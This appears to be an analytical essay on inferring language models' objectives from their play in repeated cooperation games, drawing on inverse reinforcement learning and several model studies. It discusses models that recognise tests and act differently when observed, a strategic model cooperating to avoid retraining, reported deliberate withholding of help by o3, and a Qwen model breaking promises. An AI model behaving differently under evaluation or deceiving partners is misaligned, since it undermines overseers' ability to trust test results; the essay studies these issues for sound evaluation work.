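The second player dislikes exploiting a cooperator and enjoys paying back a defector. Against the coin-tosser, the selfish player and the second player each gain an average of 1 by defecting, so they defect equally often in every state. Against Always Cooperate, the selfish player still defects, but the second player cooperates. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an observer infers a reward in one environment and the consequences of actions then change, almost any action may be optimal under the inferred reward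 in the states where those consequences changed.

### Wrong assumptions about the player

To infer a reward, an observer has to assume something about how the player turns rewards into choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a small error in the assumed discount factor, or in how the environment is assumed to respond, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

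The selfish player with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 cooperates with Tit-for-Tat 85% of the time. Suppose the observer knows β and wants to estimate $w$, the weight the player gives to the opponent's points. The true value of $w$ is 0.

| Discount factor the observer assumes | Inferred weight on the opponent's points |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.90 |

An observer who assumes the player considers only the current round would conclude that the player is nearly utilitarian. A language model that learned from text and plays from a prompt may have no fixed discount factor.

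The player may not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that for other kinds of discounting, behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy by the player's own standard. Constant-factor discounting is the only kind that never leads a player to change its mind as time passes. In the paper's example, a person buys a gym membership for 1 point, expecting to lose 16 points by exercising and then gain 30. If the person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

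Something similar can happen against Tit-for-Tat. Suppose a selfish player counts this round and the next equally and ignores all later rounds. In each round, its best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next. When the next round comes, it postpones the defection for the same reason. It therefore keeps cooperating while planning to defect, and its actions match those of a patient player that plans to cooperate throughout.

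### Three pairs of players

A utilitarian and a player with the rule "always cooperate" make the same moves against most standard opponents in the game of giving. A payoff sweep separates them once cooperating lowers the total payoff, as the coordination game did for the utilitarian-trained Gemma model. They should also differ within the original game when a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift opponent has just exploited the model and several rounds remain. A utilitarian should then defect once to bring back mutual cooperation, while the other player keeps cooperating. The tester would have to tell the model the opponent's rule. A defection would then be good evidence against "always cooperate", but continued cooperation could just mean that the model didn't work out that defecting once would help.

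A norm-follower and a strategic player who expects retaliation both cooperate with a partner who has always cooperated. Only the strategic player defects in an announced last round, or when the tester says that the opponent's moves were fixed in advance, because the opponent then cannot retaliate. However, a strategic player might also expect retaliation from outside the game, for example from a developer who reads the log and retrains models that defect. If avoiding that matters more to it than the 1 point it would gain by defecting, it will cooperate in the last round too, and no observation in this game would distinguish it from the norm-follower.

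A selfish player with mistaken beliefs can act the same way as a generous player with correct ones. For example, the opponent may choose each move by tossing a coin. The selfish player wrongly believes the opponent is playing Tit-for-Tat, so it cooperates to earn cooperation in the next round. The generous player knows that its moves don't affect the opponent's, but cooperates because it values the opponent's points at more than a third of its own. Both cooperate in all four states, so their action rates alone cannot distinguish them unless the selfish player learns from experience. The tester can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the model's moves. The tester can also state the opponent's rule in the prompt, after which the selfish player should stop cooperating and the generous one should continue.

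This last pair illustrates a general difficulty in learning both a player's reward and its way of making decisions from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which Skalse and Abate summarise in their 2024 paper, shows that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some simple explanations are useless. One such explanation is that the player is flawless and is rewarded only for doing exactly what it did.

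### Goals stated in the prompt

Language models add a complication because their prompts may specify an objective. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told every model to maximise its total score. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one tournament, where each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its choices and GPT-4o-mini in 95.7%.

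Gemini's play fits a selfish objective, but it fits equally well with a model that has no such objective and simply follows the prompt. GPT-4o-mini may have ignored the instruction, misjudged the game or taken "total score" to include the other player's points. One of its written explanations from that tournament gave "a higher total score for both players" as a reason to cooperate.

Changing the stated goal helps distinguish these possibilities. The table gives the predictions for an announced last round in the game of giving, after the opponent has cooperated.

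| Model | Prompt asks for own score | Prompt asks for combined score | No stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | Defect | Cooperate | **No prediction** |
| Selfish whatever the prompt | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Norm-following or utilitarian whatever the prompt | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A real model will probably fall between these rows, with a learned tendency that some instructions override. The tester should then report the objective together with the prompt. Tennant and colleagues asked the model for the highest possible score in their core training prompt, so cooperation under that prompt is better evidence of what training changed than cooperation under an instruction to cooperate.

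A prompt can also suggest a goal without stating one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of a group that must reach a shared target in a fixed number of rounds. A model that only divides the target equally, an obvious response to those numbers, will look cooperative. The study therefore varies the risk to the group, tests whether models choose actions that are worse whatever the others do, and compares their play with the best response to fixed partners.

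### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, "test" and "real use" become two more states that its actions can depend on. The tester collects data only in the test state, and even exact action rates from tests would not determine the rates in real use. Skalse and colleagues found that a player's behaviour puts almost no constraint on the reward in states the player never visits.

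A model can easily recognise the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it appears in so much writing about cooperation. Neutral action names and unfamiliar stories make recognition less likely. A tester can also build the same payoffs into an ordinary task, such as two assistants sharing a computing budget, and compare the action rates in the two versions. A large difference would show that the setting matters, but it could come from either the change of story or the model recognising a test. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions or neither.

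### Reasons the model gives

A model's written reasoning is evidence that action rates leave out. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations from seven tournaments in which language models played against classic strategies and each other. The models wrote an explanation before giving each move. A Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, which come from the same model families as some of the players, classified a random tenth of the explanations by whether they mentioned the game's length and whether they described the opponent's likely behaviour. The two classifiers agreed on 84% of the labels for game length and 87% of those for opponent behaviour. After correcting for chance, their agreement was substantial for game length (a kappa of 0.75) and moderate for opponent behaviour (0.60).

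Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reach their decisions through their reasoning, partly because certain kinds of reasoning go with certain moves. After a defection, GPT-4o-mini retaliated 76% of the time when its explanation described the opponent and never when it did not. But the classification may have produced much of this correlation. One of the two classifiers counted any explanation that reacted to the opponent's past moves as describing the opponent, and a model can hardly explain retaliation without mentioning what it is retaliating against. The history of play could also cause both the explanation and the move.

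In the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, only one of the 146 sampled Gemini explanations that mentioned the length of the game led to cooperation. In that one, Gemini calculated an expected length of 4 rounds instead of the correct 1.33. An expected length of 4 rounds implies a 75% chance of another round, which is above the two-thirds threshold for cooperating with Tit-for-Tat at these payoffs. The true chance was 25%. Cooperating was therefore a poor choice that seemed sensible because of Gemini's error, but someone who saw only the action could have mistaken it for generosity.

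In another case, GPT-4o-mini cooperated just after its opponent had defected, but its explanation was that both players had cooperated in every round so far. The model seems to have misread the record and reciprocated cooperation that had not happened. An analyst who saw only the moves would count this as forgiveness.

Two cases cannot show how often reasoning determines the move. A direct test would be to correct the 4 to 1.33 in Gemini's text, let the model continue from there and count how often it still cooperated. The correction would have to be hard to notice, since some models can detect edits to their earlier output.

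Some explanations that models give do not account for their choices. In a tournament where games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Claude 3 Haiku justified one defection by the "high probability" that the game would end. But it cooperated in 96% of its choices under the same 10% chance, so that chance cannot explain why it defected this time. The profiles of these models are also out of date. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's.

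*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined models' private reasoning to find out why some withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times. The study concludes that o3 withheld help deliberately and had not misunderstood the cooperative objective. Yet the task had no market, and helping unconditionally was better than any trade. The reasoning is good evidence that o3 withheld help on purpose, but it may have done so because, like the selfish player in the third pair, it held a false belief about what bargaining could achieve.

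Messages to other players are less trustworthy than private reasoning, because sending them is a move in the game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3% of them.

A model's stated reasons are most useful when the tester can check them. If the model is wrong about past moves or the expected length of the game, that error may explain a puzzling choice. The tester can't check a claim to value fairness in the same way. Models are trained on a great deal of writing in which people justify cooperation, and can produce such a justification whatever led to the move. The tester can still use the claim to decide which belief or payoff to change next.

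### Cooperation that lapsed with strangers

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, a February 2026 preprint by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, combines several of these kinds of evidence. Groups of ten agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its wealth to put into a pool. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.3 to the giver and 3 to the group as a whole. Some groups included one or two programmed agents, called anchors, that always contributed everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and stated in each round what they expected the others to contribute.

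Without anchors, contributions started at around 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchor stopped most of the decline, and two turned it into a rise. Each agent then played one round with "9 new strangers" and no anchors. It kept a summary of its beliefs but no record of contributions. Earlier experience with anchors had no significant overall effect on how much agents gave in this round. Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors had made agents comply but had not led them to internalise a norm.

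The abstract reports that most agents reverted to self-interest, but the results differ by model. GPT-4.1 gave very little to the strangers, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini remained highly generous. GPT-4.1 gave more if it had previously played with two anchors in a group where everyone could see each agent's contribution.

The final round changed both the partners and the incentives. With no later rounds, a strategic player should stop contributing even if its objective has not changed. GPT-4.1's drop in contributions is good evidence against a utilitarian objective, since contributing still tripled the tokens. But the drop does not distinguish a strategic player from one that contributes only when it expects others to. A longer game with strangers would be a better test of whether a norm carries over, because it would change the partners but keep the incentives to cooperate.

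Hu and colleagues asked agents what they expected the others to contribute, which was a good way to separate beliefs from generosity, but the measure they built from the answers is hard to interpret. They subtracted each agent's expectation of the others from its own contribution, and read the lower values in groups with anchors as free-riding. Suppose every ordinary agent contributes 55% with or without anchors. If two anchors raise the others' average to 65%, an agent with accurate expectations scores −10 points instead of 0, even though it is just as generous as before.

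GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected others to when contributions were public and two anchors were present. Hu and colleagues suggest that it was feigning altruism under scrutiny. But the other players were the ones watching, and they could respond, so a strategic player had a reason to give more. The result does not show how GPT-4.1 behaves when it thinks a tester is watching.

### Claims about a declared set of games

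A tester can avoid much of this ambiguity by listing the candidate objectives and the games in advance and limiting the claim to them, rather than claiming to have found the model's objective. For example, the tester might claim that, of the norm-following, utilitarian, strategic and myopic objectives, only the norm-following one predicts the model's choices in giving games with $b$ between 0.5 and 4, against six named opponents and under three versions of the prompt.

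Skalse and colleagues' work supports this approach. Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if the same behaviour is optimal under all the rewards that fit the data, wherever the developer will use the model. Varying the payoffs and opponents also helps, because observing behaviour in several environments can rule out rewards that fit the behaviour in any single one.

The narrower claim still depends on which objectives are on the list. The best-fitting of four objectives may still describe the model poorly, just as the best-fitting strategy on a list may be one the model does not play. The tester should therefore decide beforehand which results would count against all four. The tester should also list the beliefs the model may hold about its opponent, because a strategic objective with unrestricted beliefs can explain almost any pattern of cooperation.

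The claim also carries no guarantee outside the declared games. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the same conclusion for the standard models of behaviour. A reward inferred in one environment is safe to use there but may fail in a new one. These are worst-case results that allow for every conceivable reward, however contrived. A trained model has probably learned something simpler, but that simpler objective may not be the one it was trained on. "Always cooperate" is simpler than "maximise the total", and it better described the Gemma model trained on the total.

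The limits of conditional action rates matter very little if the model will only play games like those in the test, because the developer needs to predict its moves and can do so. The limits matter much more if the developer trained the model on games in the hope that it would treat people well when it negotiates a contract or manages somebody's money. No family of two-action games includes those situations, so the developer would have to test the model in them as well.
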